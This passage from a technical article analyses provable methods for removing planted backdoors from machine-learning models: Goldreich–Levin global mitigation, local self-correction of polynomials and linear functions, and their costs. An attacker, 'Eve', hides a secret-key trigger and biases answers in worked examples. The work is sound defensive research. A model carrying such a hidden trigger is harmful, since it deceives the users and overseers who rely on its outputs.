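Measure the distance between two functions by the root of their mean squared difference. The suspect model f lies within √ε₀ of the labels, and so does the τ-heavy function h. The distance from f to h is therefore at most 2√ε₀. By Parseval's theorem,

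Σ (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))² ≤ 4ε₀.

No single term can exceed the whole sum, so every coefficient of f is within 2√ε₀ of the corresponding coefficient of h. The condition ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)² makes this at most τ/3. Each set S then falls under one of two cases:

- if ĥ(S) is not zero, it is at least τ in size, so f̂(S) is at least τ − τ/3 = 2τ/3 in size;
- if ĥ(S) is zero, f̂(S) is at most τ/3 in size.

Thus no coefficient of f lies between τ/3 and 2τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm must list every set whose coefficient is at least 2τ/3 and exclude every set whose coefficient is below τ/2. It may list or exclude sets with coefficients in between, but f has none. Except with negligible probability, the list therefore consists of exactly the sets on which h has non-zero coefficients.

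Eve can still choose among an enormous number of models. But the squares of her changes to the coefficients add up to at most 4ε₀, which is at most τ²/9, and she would need a larger squared change in a single coefficient to put its place on the list in doubt.

The rest follows quickly. The output g depends only on the list and the clean samples. The list is the same for every permitted f, and Eve has no hand in the samples, so the distribution of g is the same too, apart from the negligible chance that the search fails. The canonical distribution in this proof is what Algorithm 1 would output if the defender ran it on h instead of f. It varies from run to run because the clean samples do. (Strictly, it also changes with s, since a larger s means more samples, whereas the formal definition fixes the canonical distribution before s. This seems harmless, because the distribution still does not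 depend on f.)

The accuracy guarantee holds for a similar reason. Both g and h have coefficients of zero on the sets outside the list, so they lose the same amount there. On the listed sets, g uses close estimates of the best possible coefficients, so it can do worse than h only by the small error in those estimates.

### Majority of three bits among twenty

All of this can be checked by hand in a small example. Suppose a tax filing consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, with yes encoded as +1, and is fraudulent exactly when at least two of the first three answers are yes. The other 17 answers are irrelevant. The theorem applies only if all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible filings are equally likely.

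The target function is the majority function from above, so τ = ½. The corollary allows an error rate of (1/24)² = 1/576, or about 1,820 filings. Eve may reverse the model's answer on any 1,820 filings she chooses.

Suppose she uses the last ten answers as a secret key. When they match a pattern that only she knows, her model gives the opposite of the correct verdict. This affects 1,024 filings, well within the limit.

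| Sets of positions | True function | Eve's model | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 0.5 | 0.499 | yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | −0.5 | −0.499 | yes |
| 4,092 sets that include key positions | 0 | ±0.001 | no |
| the other 1,044,480 sets | 0 | 0 | no |

The backdoor is spread across the coefficients of thousands of sets, each with a tiny share. The cutoffs for the list are 2τ/3 = 0.333 and τ/2 = 0.25, and no coefficient in Eve's model is close to either.

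She cannot do better by choosing the filings more cleverly. Reversing one answer changes f(x)·χ_S(x) by 2 at a single input, so reversing any 1,820 answers changes the average by at most 2 × 1,820 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0035, for every set S. The four large coefficients stay above 0.496 in size and all the others stay below 0.004, so the list is always {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}.

The algorithm first splits by position 1, which leaves two groups of weight about ½ each. The second split leaves four groups of weight about ¼ each. At each of the remaining 18 stages, the algorithm splits four groups into eight and discards the four that are nearly empty. In total, it estimates 2 + 4 + 18 × 8 = 150 weights instead of more than a million coefficients.

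The office next has auditors label some random filings. Suppose the samples give estimates of 0.52, 0.47, 0.49 and −0.51. The cleaned model before taking the sign is

g(x) = 0.52x₁ + 0.47x₂ + 0.49x₃ − 0.51x₁x₂x₃.

With three yes answers, g is 0.97. With yes, yes and no, it is 1.01. The sign is +1 both times, which is correct.

More generally, the true function is always +1 or −1, so the sign of g can be wrong only if g is off by at least 1. If each of the four estimates is off by less than ¼, their errors add up to less than 1, and the sign of g is correct on all 1,048,576 filings. With m clean samples, the probability that any of the four estimates is off by ¼ or more is at most 8e^(−m/32), by Hoeffding's inequality. For m = 500, that is less than one in 700,000.

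The backdoor is then completely gone, as anyone can see, because the last 17 answers do not appear in the formula. Such exact recovery and such a readable formula are not typical. The recovery is exact here because the labels follow the majority function without noise. In general, the cleaned model is only about as accurate as the theorem guarantees. The formula here has only four terms, but for τ = 0.01 the bound of 4/τ² allows 40,000.

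### Where the argument breaks

If the permitted error is too large, the attacker, Eve, can remove a whole term from the model. In the example in Remark 6.4, the labels exactly follow a function whose coefficients for the sets S₁ and S₂ both equal τ. Eve can deliver this function without its S₁ term or without its S₂ term, and by Parseval's theorem either version has a squared loss of exactly τ². The Goldreich–Levin algorithm cannot find a term that the model lacks, so the cleaned model also lacks whichever term Eve chose to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that their technique appears to need an ε₀ strictly below τ², and that going beyond that limit would take new ideas.

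The paper's example uses real-valued functions, since removing a term from a ±1-valued function usually leaves a function that isn't ±1-valued. But the same failure can occur with classifiers, as the majority function shows. A model that returns x₁ agrees with the majority of three bits on 75% of inputs, and its error rate of ¼ happens to equal τ². The list for this model contains only {1}. The clean samples give a coefficient of about ½, and the sign of ½x₁ is x₁, so the cleaned model is the one Eve supplied. She could equally have supplied x₂ or x₃, so she can choose which single bit determines the cleaned model's output.

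The proven threshold is far from this failure, and at least for classifiers the corollary seems much stricter than necessary. It derives its condition by converting error rates into squared losses. A more direct argument uses O'Donnell's formula for agreement. If f and h each have an error rate of at most ε₀, they disagree on at most a fraction 2ε₀ of inputs, so no coefficient differs by more than 4ε₀. An error rate of at most τ/12 therefore keeps every difference within τ/3, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This argument, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not make, relaxes the limit on the error rate from (τ/12)² to τ/12, a large improvement when τ is small. For a decision tree of depth 10, the corollary requires a suspect model that errs on at most one input in 38 million, while the direct argument allows one in 6,144. In the majority example, the limit rises from 1,820 filings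 to about 43,700. This does not conflict with Remark 6.4, whose models are not classifiers.

The defender also has to know τ, because Algorithm 1 takes it as an input. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) describes this difficulty in practice. It used the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find which parities resembled the outputs of TurboAE, a neural network that encodes messages. The right threshold wasn't known in advance, so the paper chose it by experiment, along with the number of queries. It tried between 10 and 800 queries, with ten runs for each number, and the smallest numbers produced a wrong list for one of the network's three outputs.

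If the defender guesses τ too low, the theorem still applies, because a ½-heavy function is also ¼-heavy, but the suspect model has to be more accurate and the defender needs more clean samples. If the guess is too high, some genuine coefficients of the target function may lie close to the cutoff, where Eve can push them onto or off the list with very few changes. The defender cannot tell from the suspect model's accuracy which mistake they have made, so an uncertain defender should guess low and look for a better model.

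## The case for cleaning one answer at a time

A global mitigator must recover the whole target function before it can return a single answer. Most of this work is unnecessary for a user who needs only a few answers. Suppose the target function is a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 numerical features. It has 176,851 coefficients, and learning it generally takes at least that many clean samples. Along any straight line, the same polynomial has only four coefficients. A defender who wants the value at one input x* can choose a line through x*, find the four coefficients on that line, and use them to compute the value at x*.

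All the local mitigators that Goldwasser and colleagues construct clean one answer at a time. For the basic ones, which handle linear functions and polynomials, the number of queries does not depend on the number of features. They need no clean samples except those the defender uses once to check the model's accuracy. They also accept numerical features, whereas the global mitigator works only on strings of bits. However, the defender loses precision, because small errors in the model's answers can grow considerably when the mitigator uses them to compute the answer for the input x*.

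### Polynomials in exact arithmetic

The method is simplest over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Let f be a polynomial in n variables over a field F. Its total degree d is the largest number of variables that any term multiplies together, counting repeats, so x₁²x₂ has degree 3. Alam and Saalmann explain how to recover f(x*) from a suspect model M that is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs:

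1. draw a random point b, and consider the line ℓ(t) = x* + t·b;
2. query M at the d + 1 points ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1);
3. find the only polynomial p(t) of degree at most d that passes through these values;
4. output p(0), which is the value at x*.

The field must have at least d + 2 elements, so that the numbers 0 to d + 1 are all different. The procedure is called Reed–Muller local decoding, after a family of error-correcting codes that store a message as the values of a polynomial. Alam and Saalmann credit it to *Self-testing/correcting for polynomials and for approximate functions*, a 1991 paper by Peter Gemmell, Richard Lipton and others.

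For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 11 and x* = (2, 5), the true value is 13, which is 2 modulo 11. With b = (4, 7), the line x* + tb passes through (6, 1), (10, 8) and (3, 4) at t = 1, 2 and 3, where f equals 9, 6 and 4. Any polynomial p of degree at most 2 satisfies p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3). The defender can therefore compute f(2, 5) as 27 − 18 + 4 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, without querying the model at (2, 5).

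The trial can fail only if M is wrong at one of the three points. Since b is uniformly random and t is not zero, t·b is uniformly random too, and so is x* + t·b for any x*. Each query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability at most 1/9, and all three answers are right with probability at least 2/3. The defender repeats the trial with a fresh b each time and takes the most common result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 250 trials leave a chance of failure below one in a million. For a quadratic polynomial, that takes 750 queries, regardless of the number of variables.

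### Why the same line fails over the real numbers

The local theorems concern real-valued features in a bounded region X of n-dimensional space. They assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over X and that X is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. In modular arithmetic, adding a uniformly random number to x* always gives a uniformly random number because numbers wrap around, which they don't do in a bounded region of real numbers.

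Suppose x* is the origin and b is a random point in the n-dimensional unit ball, which contains every point within 1 of the origin. Then ℓ(1) = b is a typical input, but ℓ(2) = 2b falls outside the ball unless b is within ½ of the origin, which happens with probability 2^(−n). The defender can't infer anything about the model's accuracy outside the ball from its average accuracy.

Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because the point ℓ(½) = b/2 is always in the inner ball of radius ½. With 100 features, this ball is 2^(−100) of the volume, so Eve can give any answers throughout it and no test of average accuracy will expose her. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same problem for linear functions when the defender splits x* into u and x* − u, as the self-corrector for remainders does. The point u can be a random input, but x* − u may not be in X, and its distribution depends on x*, which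 the attacker chose.

### Redrawing the distance

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem with their correlated sampling lemma. For any x* in X, it produces two points on a straight line with x*, each of which, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over X:

1. draw x uniformly from X;
2. follow the ray from x* through x until it reaches the boundary of X, and let t be the length of this segment;
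3. draw a new distance r′ between 0 and t, with density proportional to r^(n−1), or exactly n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ;
4. let x′ be the point on the segment at distance r′ from x*.

For the third step, the defender can draw a random number v between 0 and 1 and set r′ = t·v^(1/n).

The unit ball shows why the distance should not be redrawn uniformly between 0 and t. A ball of radius r has rⁿ times the volume of the unit ball, so a random input lies within r of the centre with probability rⁿ. The derivative of this probability, n·r^(n−1), is the density in the lemma. With n = 100, half of all inputs lie more than 0.993 from the centre, but a uniform redraw would place half of the new points within ½ of it. Eve could then spoil half of these queries by corrupting the inner ball, with almost no loss in her model's accuracy.

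In the uniform redraw, x′ is meant to be "a random input that happens to lie on this line". Because a line has no volume, this phrase has no definite meaning until we say how to thicken the line. If we thicken it into a tube of constant width, all distances are equally likely. But the lemma selects the line by drawing a direction from x*, and a narrow bundle of directions forms a cone. The cone's cross-section at distance r from x* is proportional to r^(n−1), so it contains far more inputs at large distances. This ambiguity is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

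The same reasoning proves the lemma for any convex region and any x* in it. In each direction from x*, the distance r of a random input has a density proportional to r^(n−1) up to the boundary, with no gaps because the region is convex. The procedure keeps the direction of x and draws a new distance from the same distribution, so x′ has the same distribution as x. The defender can redraw the distance several times to get more points on the same line.

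### Two points and a median

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Along any ray from x*, its value changes at a constant rate, so two points are enough to work out its value at x*. If the two points x and x′ lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the defender calculates

λ = r / (r − r′) and estimate = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′).

Suppose the distances are 0.9 and 0.6, and the model returns 2.9 and 2.6. Then λ = 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the estimate is −2 × 2.9 + 3 × 2.6 = 2.0. The value falls by 0.3 when the distance falls by 0.3, so over the remaining distance of 0.6 it should fall by another 0.6, from 2.6 to 2.0.

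The weights of −2 and 3 also magnify errors. If each answer can be off by up to e, the estimate can be off by up to 5e. For example, if Eve's model returns 2.89 and 2.61, each off by 0.01, the estimate becomes −5.78 + 7.83 = 2.05, which is off by 0.05.

Errors are magnified more when there are more features, because random inputs concentrate near the boundary and the two distances become nearly equal. The defender then has to extrapolate a long way from two points that are close together. In the unit ball with n = 100 and x* at the centre, a quarter of all inputs lie within 0.986 of the centre and another quarter lie beyond 0.997. A trial with these two distances has weights of about 92 and −91, so errors can grow about 180-fold. As n increases, the typical gap between the distances shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so errors grow in proportion to n.

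The basic linear mitigator, Algorithm 2 in the paper, repeats such trials and combines them:

1. use the correlated sampling lemma to draw x and x′, and calculate λ;
2. discard the trial if λ is larger than 4n in size;
3. otherwise query the model at both points and record the estimate;
4. after 320s trials, output the median of the recorded estimates.

The second step discards trials in which the two distances are too close to give a useful estimate. With probability 1/8, one distance falls in the lowest quarter of its range of likely values and the other in the highest. λ is then at most 4n, so at least one trial in eight survives. Eve cannot influence which trials the mitigator discards, because that depends only on the distances.

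The final step takes the median of the estimates because Eve's wrong answers can be arbitrarily large. A single one could shift an average by any amount, but it can't move the median far as long as most of the estimates are good.

As described earlier, Theorem 7.1 guarantees a tolerance of δ for the cleaned answer when the suspect model has a tolerance of δ/(20n). Both the model and the target function are usually within δ/(20n) of the true label, so they are usually within δ/(10n) of each other. In a surviving trial, the sizes of the two weights add up to at most 9n, so the estimate is within 0.9δ of the target function at x*.

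This argument fails for some trials because the model or the labels may miss the tolerance on a fraction ε of inputs. With two points and two possible misses at each, the chance of a miss is at most 4ε. Discarding trials makes the surviving points slightly untypical, but since at least an eighth survive, a miss is at most eight times as likely among them. With ε = 1/100, at most 32% of surviving trials are bad on average, and the median needs fewer than half to be bad. (The printed proof takes the value at x from a clean label, whereas the algorithm queries the model there. The error bound in the proof covers the model's answers at both points, so the theorem still holds.)

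The mitigator makes at most 640·s queries, or 12,800 for s = 20, however many features n the input has. Its running time is proportional to s·n. No method that makes that many queries could be much faster, because writing down s inputs of n features already takes time proportional to s·n.

### Subtracting the attacker's bias

The median protects the defender against wildly wrong answers but not against small errors that all point the same way. In the example, Eve made the model's answer slightly too low at the far point and slightly too high at the near one. If she does this on every line through x*, every trial's estimate is too high, and so is the median. Because each error is tiny, she can steer the answer within its band while keeping her model as accurate as the theorem requires.

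Goldwasser and colleagues counter this in Theorem 7.7 by measuring Eve's errors with clean samples and subtracting their effect. The theorem assumes that the labels follow an affine function apart from benign noise, in the sense given earlier. Without this assumption, the defender could not tell a bias in the labels from a bias in the model. Algorithm 4 proceeds as follows:

1. take s clean samples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and redraw the distance of each xᵢ from x* to get a second point xᵢ′;
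2. discard a sample if either of its weights, λᵢ or 1 − λᵢ, is larger than 4n in size;
3. for each remaining sample, calculate the estimate gᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)·yᵢ + λᵢ·f(xᵢ′), which uses the clean label at the first point and the model's answer at the second;
4. also calculate a correction bᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), which measures the model's error at the first point;
5. divide the samples into pairs, and within each pair subtract the correction of one sample from the estimate of the other;
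6. combine these differences into one answer.

Eve affects an estimate only through her error at xᵢ′, and a correction only through her error at the other sample's first point, with each error multiplied by the weight of its point. The two points on each line are interchangeable, because either could have been drawn first. So Eve's contributions to the estimate and to the correction have the same distribution, and their difference is symmetric about zero, whatever errors she chose. The noise in the labels is symmetric too, so the differences in step 5 are symmetric about the true value at x*.

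To check this in the example, suppose that every trial has distances of 0.9 and 0.6 in one order or the other, that the labels have no noise, and that Eve's errors are again −0.01 at the far point and +0.01 at the near one. If the clean label belongs to the far point, the estimate is −2 × 2.9 + 3 × 2.61 = 2.03. If it belongs to the near point, the estimate is 3 × 2.6 − 2 × 2.89 = 2.02. The corrections in these two cases are 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting a correction from an estimate gives 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 or 1.99, and all four combinations are equally likely. The average is 2.00, so the errors that moved the basic mitigator's answer to 2.05 now cancel on average.

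The estimate and the correction must come from different samples because the difference between two quantities with the same distribution can be asymmetric around zero unless they are independent. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a pair (X, Y) that is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). Both X and Y take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, but X − Y is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Its average is zero but its median is −1, which would matter because the last step of the algorithm uses medians.

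### Medians first, then an average

At this stage the defender has a list of values that are symmetric about the right answer. Most are reasonably close to it, but some may be wildly wrong. An average would be unbiased if it existed, but wild values can distort it. A single median over the whole list resists them but may never settle on the right answer. For instance, if the right answer is 0 and the good values are all −1 or 1, the median of an odd number of them is always −1 or 1.

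Goldwasser and colleagues combine the two in a mean-of-medians estimator. It splits m values into about √m batches of √m values each, takes the median of every batch, and outputs the average of these medians. Theorem 8.1 requires that the distribution of the values is symmetric about a centre μ and that at least two thirds of it lies within some distance B of μ. The estimator then has two properties:

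- it is unbiased, because reflecting every value about μ would reflect the medians too, without changing how likely they are;
- it misses μ by η or more with probability at most 4·exp(−γ√m), where γ is the smaller of 1/100 and 2η²/B², once there are roughly 10,000 values.

Statisticians more often use the reverse procedure, median-of-means, which averages within each batch and then takes the median. But a single wild value ruins the average of its batch. If a third of all values are wild, a batch of two has a 5/9 chance of containing at least one, and the chance is higher for larger batches. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which a third of all values equal a huge number c and the rest are good values of −1 and 1, centred on 0. The error of the median-of-means grows with c.

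The illustration is less favourable to the paper's estimator than the paper implies. The batch medians settle at 1, so their average also misses the centre, although the error is 1 and does not grow with c. Theorem 8.1 does not apply because all the wild values lie on one side. Medians keep the error bounded, but it cancels only if there is symmetry, which the paired subtraction provides in Algorithm 4.

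The exponent grows with √m rather than m, so the estimator converges slowly. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a 2023 algorithm by Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel that performs better but is much more complicated. They argue that simplicity is an advantage in a security mechanism, which seems reasonable when the user has to trust the mitigator's developer.

With this estimator, Algorithm 4 uses s clean samples and 2s queries, and Theorem 7.7 shows that a tolerance of δ/n for the suspect model becomes a tolerance of (1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ for the answer. If s = √n·ln(n), which is fewer than the roughly n samples needed to learn a linear function from scratch, the final tolerance is at most δ/n^(1/10) when n is large enough. The tolerance then grows by a factor of at most n^(9/10), compared with 20n for the basic mitigator.

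This is unconvincing as a practical improvement. "Large enough" means more than 10⁵¹ features by the theorem's own formula, and the theorem's failure bound is useless at realistic values of s, as noted earlier. The unbiasedness is more valuable because it holds exactly for any number of features, but it requires clean samples for the answers themselves, which the basic mitigator doesn't.

### More points for higher degrees

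The polynomial mitigator, Algorithm 5, combines Reed–Muller decoding with the correlated sampling lemma. For a polynomial of total degree at most d, each trial has these steps:

1. draw x uniformly from X, and redraw its distance from x* d times, which gives d + 1 points on one ray;
2. query the model at all of them;
3. find the polynomial of degree at most d that passes through the d + 1 answers, as a function of distance;
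4. record its value at distance zero.

After s such trials, or s(d + 1) queries, the mitigator outputs the median of the recorded values. According to Theorem 7.12, an answer within δ₁ of the target function at x* requires a suspect model that is within δ₀ of the true label on all but a fraction ε ≤ 1/(20d) of inputs, where

δ₀ = δ₁ / (4·(80nd²)^d).

The labels must be as close to the polynomial as they are to the model. (The formula here follows Algorithm 5 and the proof. The theorem as printed can be read as multiplying by the power instead of dividing by it, which would allow the model to be far less accurate than the cleaned answer.)

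The required precision rises steeply with d because the defender now has to keep several points apart. If the values along a ray follow 2 + r², where r is the distance from x*, then the values at distances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are 2.09, 2.36 and 2.81. These distances are evenly spaced, so the weights are 3, −3 and 1, as in the example modulo 11, and the answer is 6.27 − 7.08 + 2.81 = 2.00. Errors can grow at most sevenfold. With distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the weights become 190, −360 and 171, and errors can grow 721-fold. Distances like these are common with as few as 20 features. Large weights do no harm in a finite field, because each answer is either exactly right or wrong, so the right answers have no small errors to magnify.

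The proof shows that the points are usually not too close together. It divides the possible distances, as fractions of the segment's length, into 20d² intervals that are equally likely to contain a random point. With probability at least 5/6, no two of the d + 1 points fall in the same interval or in neighbouring ones. The shortest interval, nearest the boundary where the points are most crowded, is at least 1/(40nd²) long, so any two points are then at least that far apart. A 1962 theorem by Walter Gautschi on polynomial interpolation then implies that errors grow by a factor of at most (80nd²)^d.

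All d + 1 answers are within 2δ₀ of the polynomial with probability at least 4/5. After accounting for both ways a trial can fail, its probability of success is at least 1 − 1/5 − 1/6 = 19/30. This is more than half, so the median of many trials is reliable. The proof bounds the failure probability by e^(−s/200), so the defender needs a much larger s than for linear functions. However, each unit of s requires only d + 1 queries here, instead of up to 640.

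For the cubic polynomial in 100 features at the start of this section, each trial therefore takes four queries and no clean samples, but the suspect model must be more than 10¹⁵ times as precise as the answer the defender wants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in a closely related setting that some growth of order n to a power proportional to d is unavoidable.

Their bound is still exponentially smaller than the one in *Low Degree Testing Over the Reals*, a 2023 paper by Vipul Arora and colleagues. That paper's method also corrects polynomials over the real numbers one value at a time, but its errors can grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power n^(O(d)). It also assumes that the function is close to a polynomial at every input, which rules out backdoors. However, it works when the distribution of inputs is unknown, whereas the correlated sampling lemma requires the defender to know the region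 X and the inputs to be uniform over it.

Random self-reductions also exist for some functions that are not polynomials. The system in *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) searches for them automatically, and the reductions it finds allow self-correcting versions of common machine learning components such as the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The sigmoid has such a reduction because the ratio S(x)/(1 − S(x)) equals e^x, so the ratio at x is the ratio at x + u divided by the ratio at u, for any u. To use this identity against a backdoor, a defender would still have to draw u so that both u and x + u look like typical inputs, the same problem that the correlated sampling lemma solves for polynomials.

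## What each costs, and when retraining is cheaper

Mitigation is worthwhile only if it costs significantly less than training a new model from clean samples. Goldwasser and colleagues say their local techniques need less computation than the global one, but how much a defender saves depends on the prices of clean samples, queries and computing time, which can vary widely.

### The proved costs

The table lists what the four theorems guarantee. As before, n is the number of bits or features and s is the security parameter. Running times count each arithmetic operation as one step.

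| Mitigator | Clean samples | Queries | Running time | Paid | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ-heavy functions of bits (Theorem 6.3) | O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))) | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | polynomial in n, 1/τ, s and 1/(ε₁ − ε₀) | once | time about n^(log n) with the standard method, for functions of degree log n |
| Local, linear, basic (Theorem 7.1) | none | at most 640s | O(sn) | for every input | on the order of n clean samples |
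| Local, linear, unbiased (Theorem 7.7) | s | at most 2s | O(sn) | for every input | on the order of n clean samples |
| Local, polynomial of degree d (Theorem 7.12) | none | s(d + 1) | s times a polynomial in n and d | for every input | n to a power proportional to d, in clean samples |

Every defender also needs clean samples once, to check the suspect model's accuracy.

The global theorem covers functions on bit strings, while the local theorems cover functions of real numbers, so no single theorem shows that local mitigation needs fewer resources for the same class of functions. Part of the difference in resources comes from the functions themselves, since linear functions are easy to learn and functions of degree log n are not.

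The same security parameter s also gives different guarantees in different rows. At s = 20, the basic linear mitigator fails with probability at most 8 × 10⁻⁹, while the polynomial mitigator's bound on the failure probability, e^(−s/200), is about 90%.

The unbiased linear mitigator needs new clean samples for every answer, so its advantage over retraining can disappear quickly. With n = 1,000 and the paper's suggested s = √n·ln(n), each answer takes about 218 clean samples. By the fifth input, the defender has used more than the 1,001 samples that determine an affine function when labels are noiseless. Reusing one batch avoids this, but as described earlier, an attacker may find an input on which that batch fails.

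The paper contains no experiments. The figures in the table, and the numbers derived from them below, are proved bounds.

### Functions of logarithmic degree

Goldwasser and colleagues work through one example in which global mitigation beats learning from scratch. The target function takes values ±1 and has degree at most log₂ n, which covers decision trees of depth log₂ n and juntas on log₂ n bits. The standard learner is the "low-degree" algorithm, which Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan published in 1993. It uses random samples to estimate the coefficient of every set with at most log₂ n members. The number of such sets grows faster than any polynomial in n, and the algorithm's running time is polynomial in n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even the juntas from random samples.

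The mitigator runs in time polynomial in n and s. A function of this kind is 2/n-heavy, so the mitigator extracts a list of at most 4/τ² = n² sets from the suspect model. For n = 1,024 and degree 10, that is about a million sets, compared with 3.4 × 10²³ for the standard learner. At a billion coefficients per second, the learner would need more than ten million years to go through its sets once.

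However, somebody must already have found an accurate model, either by spending that time or by knowing something about the problem that the defender doesn't. At this size, the corollary for classifiers allows that model at most one error in about 38 million inputs.

The accuracy check is demanding here, although Goldwasser and colleagues call it cheap and easy. Suppose the defender accepts the model only if it makes no mistakes on a batch of clean samples. To conclude with 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in 38 million, the defender needs a batch of 174 million samples. Under the looser condition derived earlier, which allows an error rate of τ/12, or one in 6,144, about 28,000 are enough.

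Estimating the coefficients takes clean samples too. With the constant from Hoeffding's inequality filled in, the theorem's formula gives

m = 8·(s + ln(8/τ²)) / (τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)).

For s = 20 and a target error rate of 1%, this comes to about 7 billion samples. A learner with enough time to try every junta would need far fewer. By a standard counting argument, 78,000 noiseless samples are enough for it to find a junta on 10 of the 1,024 bits with an error rate below 1%, with probability at least 1 − e^(−20). At this size, mitigation therefore takes less time than retraining but, by the proved bounds, uses many more clean samples.

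A defender who knows that the target is a junta can avoid most of that work. The list shows which 10 bits matter, and about 28,000 clean samples will almost certainly include all 1,024 combinations of those bits, so the defender can record the label for each combination.

A polynomial-time search can also be slow. The simple form of this search takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ trials at each stage, or 7 × 10¹⁰ before constant factors, because it must measure weights of size τ² to within a fraction of τ². All the groups at a stage can share these trials.

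### Parity functions: both methods on one problem

Parity functions allow a fairer comparison because both kinds of mitigation can recover them exactly. The comparison below is a new, unpublished calculation that applies the self-correction of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld to a suspect model.

Suppose an input has n = 1,000 bits, now written as 0 and 1. The target function adds up the bits in some unknown set S of positions, modulo 2. Eve's model gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs, which she chose. The labels have no noise.

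To correct a single input x*, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random string u of 1,000 bits.
2. Query the model at u and at x* + u, where the addition is bit by bit, modulo 2.
3. Add the two answers modulo 2. The contribution of u cancels, so if both answers are right, the result is f(x*).
4. Repeat with fresh random strings and take the majority result.

The method works because adding a random element to any fixed input gives a random input, which UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting* states as its starting assumption for correcting linear functions. Each query is therefore wrong with probability 10%, and a trial, which uses two queries, fails with probability at most 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of t trials is wrong with probability at most e^(−2t × 0.3²) = e^(−0.18t). To bring this below 10⁻⁹, t must be at least 20.72/0.18 = 115.1, so the defender needs 116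 trials, or **232 queries per input**.

To recover the whole function, the defender can use the fact that a linear function's values at n special inputs determine it. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, proves this for the inputs that have a 1 in a single position and 0 everywhere else. For a parity, the value at the i-th such input is 1 exactly when position i belongs to S. The defender therefore corrects these 1,000 inputs, one after another:

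1. For a total failure probability of 10⁻⁹, each correction may fail with probability 10⁻¹².
2. This requires e^(−0.18t) ≤ 10⁻¹², so t must be at least 27.63/0.18 = 153.5.
3. Each position takes 154 trials, or 308 queries.
4. All 1,000 positions take **308,000 queries, once**.

Correcting inputs one at a time takes fewer queries for up to about 1,300 inputs (308,000/232). Beyond that, a defender makes fewer queries by recovering S and computing every later answer without the model.

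These figures assume a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per input for local correction, but 10⁻⁹ in total for global recovery. If both must meet the same total failure probability, correcting 1,000 separate inputs also takes 308 queries each, and the break-even point falls to exactly 1,000 inputs, the number of unknown bits. Sharing the random strings hardly changes the break-even point. A defender who queries the model once at each random string u and reuses the answer for every position can recover S with about 154,000 queries, but reusing answers also saves nearly half the queries when correcting a batch of inputs.

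Retraining takes about 1,030 clean samples here. Each noiseless label gives one linear equation modulo 2 in the 1,000 unknown bits, and the 30 extra samples reduce the chance that the equations leave S undetermined to about 10⁻⁹. Mitigation needs far fewer. The defender can test the recovered parity on 30 clean samples, and because two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, a wrong one passes with probability 2⁻³⁰. This test also replaces the initial check of the model's accuracy, because if the model is too inaccurate, the defender either still recovers the right parity or recovers a wrong one that almost certainly fails the test.

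The defender thus makes 308,000 queries to save 1,000 clean samples. Ignoring computing time, global mitigation is cheaper than retraining if a clean label costs more than 308 queries, as it surely does when obtaining it requires an audit. Label noise would strengthen the case for mitigation, because learning a parity from noisy random samples appears to be computationally infeasible.

Local correction can also work with 30 clean samples, but the defender must first establish that the model is close to some parity. Moshkovitz's notes give a three-query linearity test, which checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for random x and y. UC Riverside calls a function approximately linear if it passes this test at least 91% of the time, and by a theorem in O'Donnell's textbook, such a function differs from some parity on at most 9% of inputs. The defender can then check whether this is the right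 parity by running local correction on the inputs of 30 clean samples and comparing the results with their labels.

### What one linear answer costs

With s = 20, the basic linear mitigator can make up to 12,800 queries per answer, more than ten times the 1,001 unknowns in an affine function of 1,000 features. The queries are still worth making if clean samples are hard to obtain.

The true requirement is much lower than the theorem suggests. The proof uses only that at least one trial in eight survives the step that discards distances too close together. When n is large, about 78% of trials survive, because the chance approaches e^(−1/4). The model or the labels then miss their tolerance in at most 4%/0.78 = 5.1% of surviving trials, compared with the 32% that the proof allows for. By Chernoff's bound, the chance that at least half of k surviving trials are bad is at most 0.442^k. With k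 = 23, this is already below the theorem's failure probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹. Discarded trials need no queries, so the same algorithm gives the same guarantee with 46 queries instead of 12,800. (Goldwasser and colleagues do not attempt this optimisation, since the constant makes no difference to their result.)

Checking accuracy may then take more data than producing the answers. The theorem requires the model to be within its tolerance on at least 99% of inputs. If the defender again insists on a batch of clean samples with no misses, and wants to be as sure of the result as of the mitigator's answer, the check takes about 1,850 clean samples. A defender with that many could instead fit a function of 1,000 features to them, using a method that tolerates a few bad labels. However, the size of the check does not depend on n, the number of features, so mitigation saves far more data when there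 are 100,000 features. A test that relied mainly on queries, like the one for parities, might further reduce the number of clean samples needed, but the paper does not develop one.

### Turning local answers into a global model

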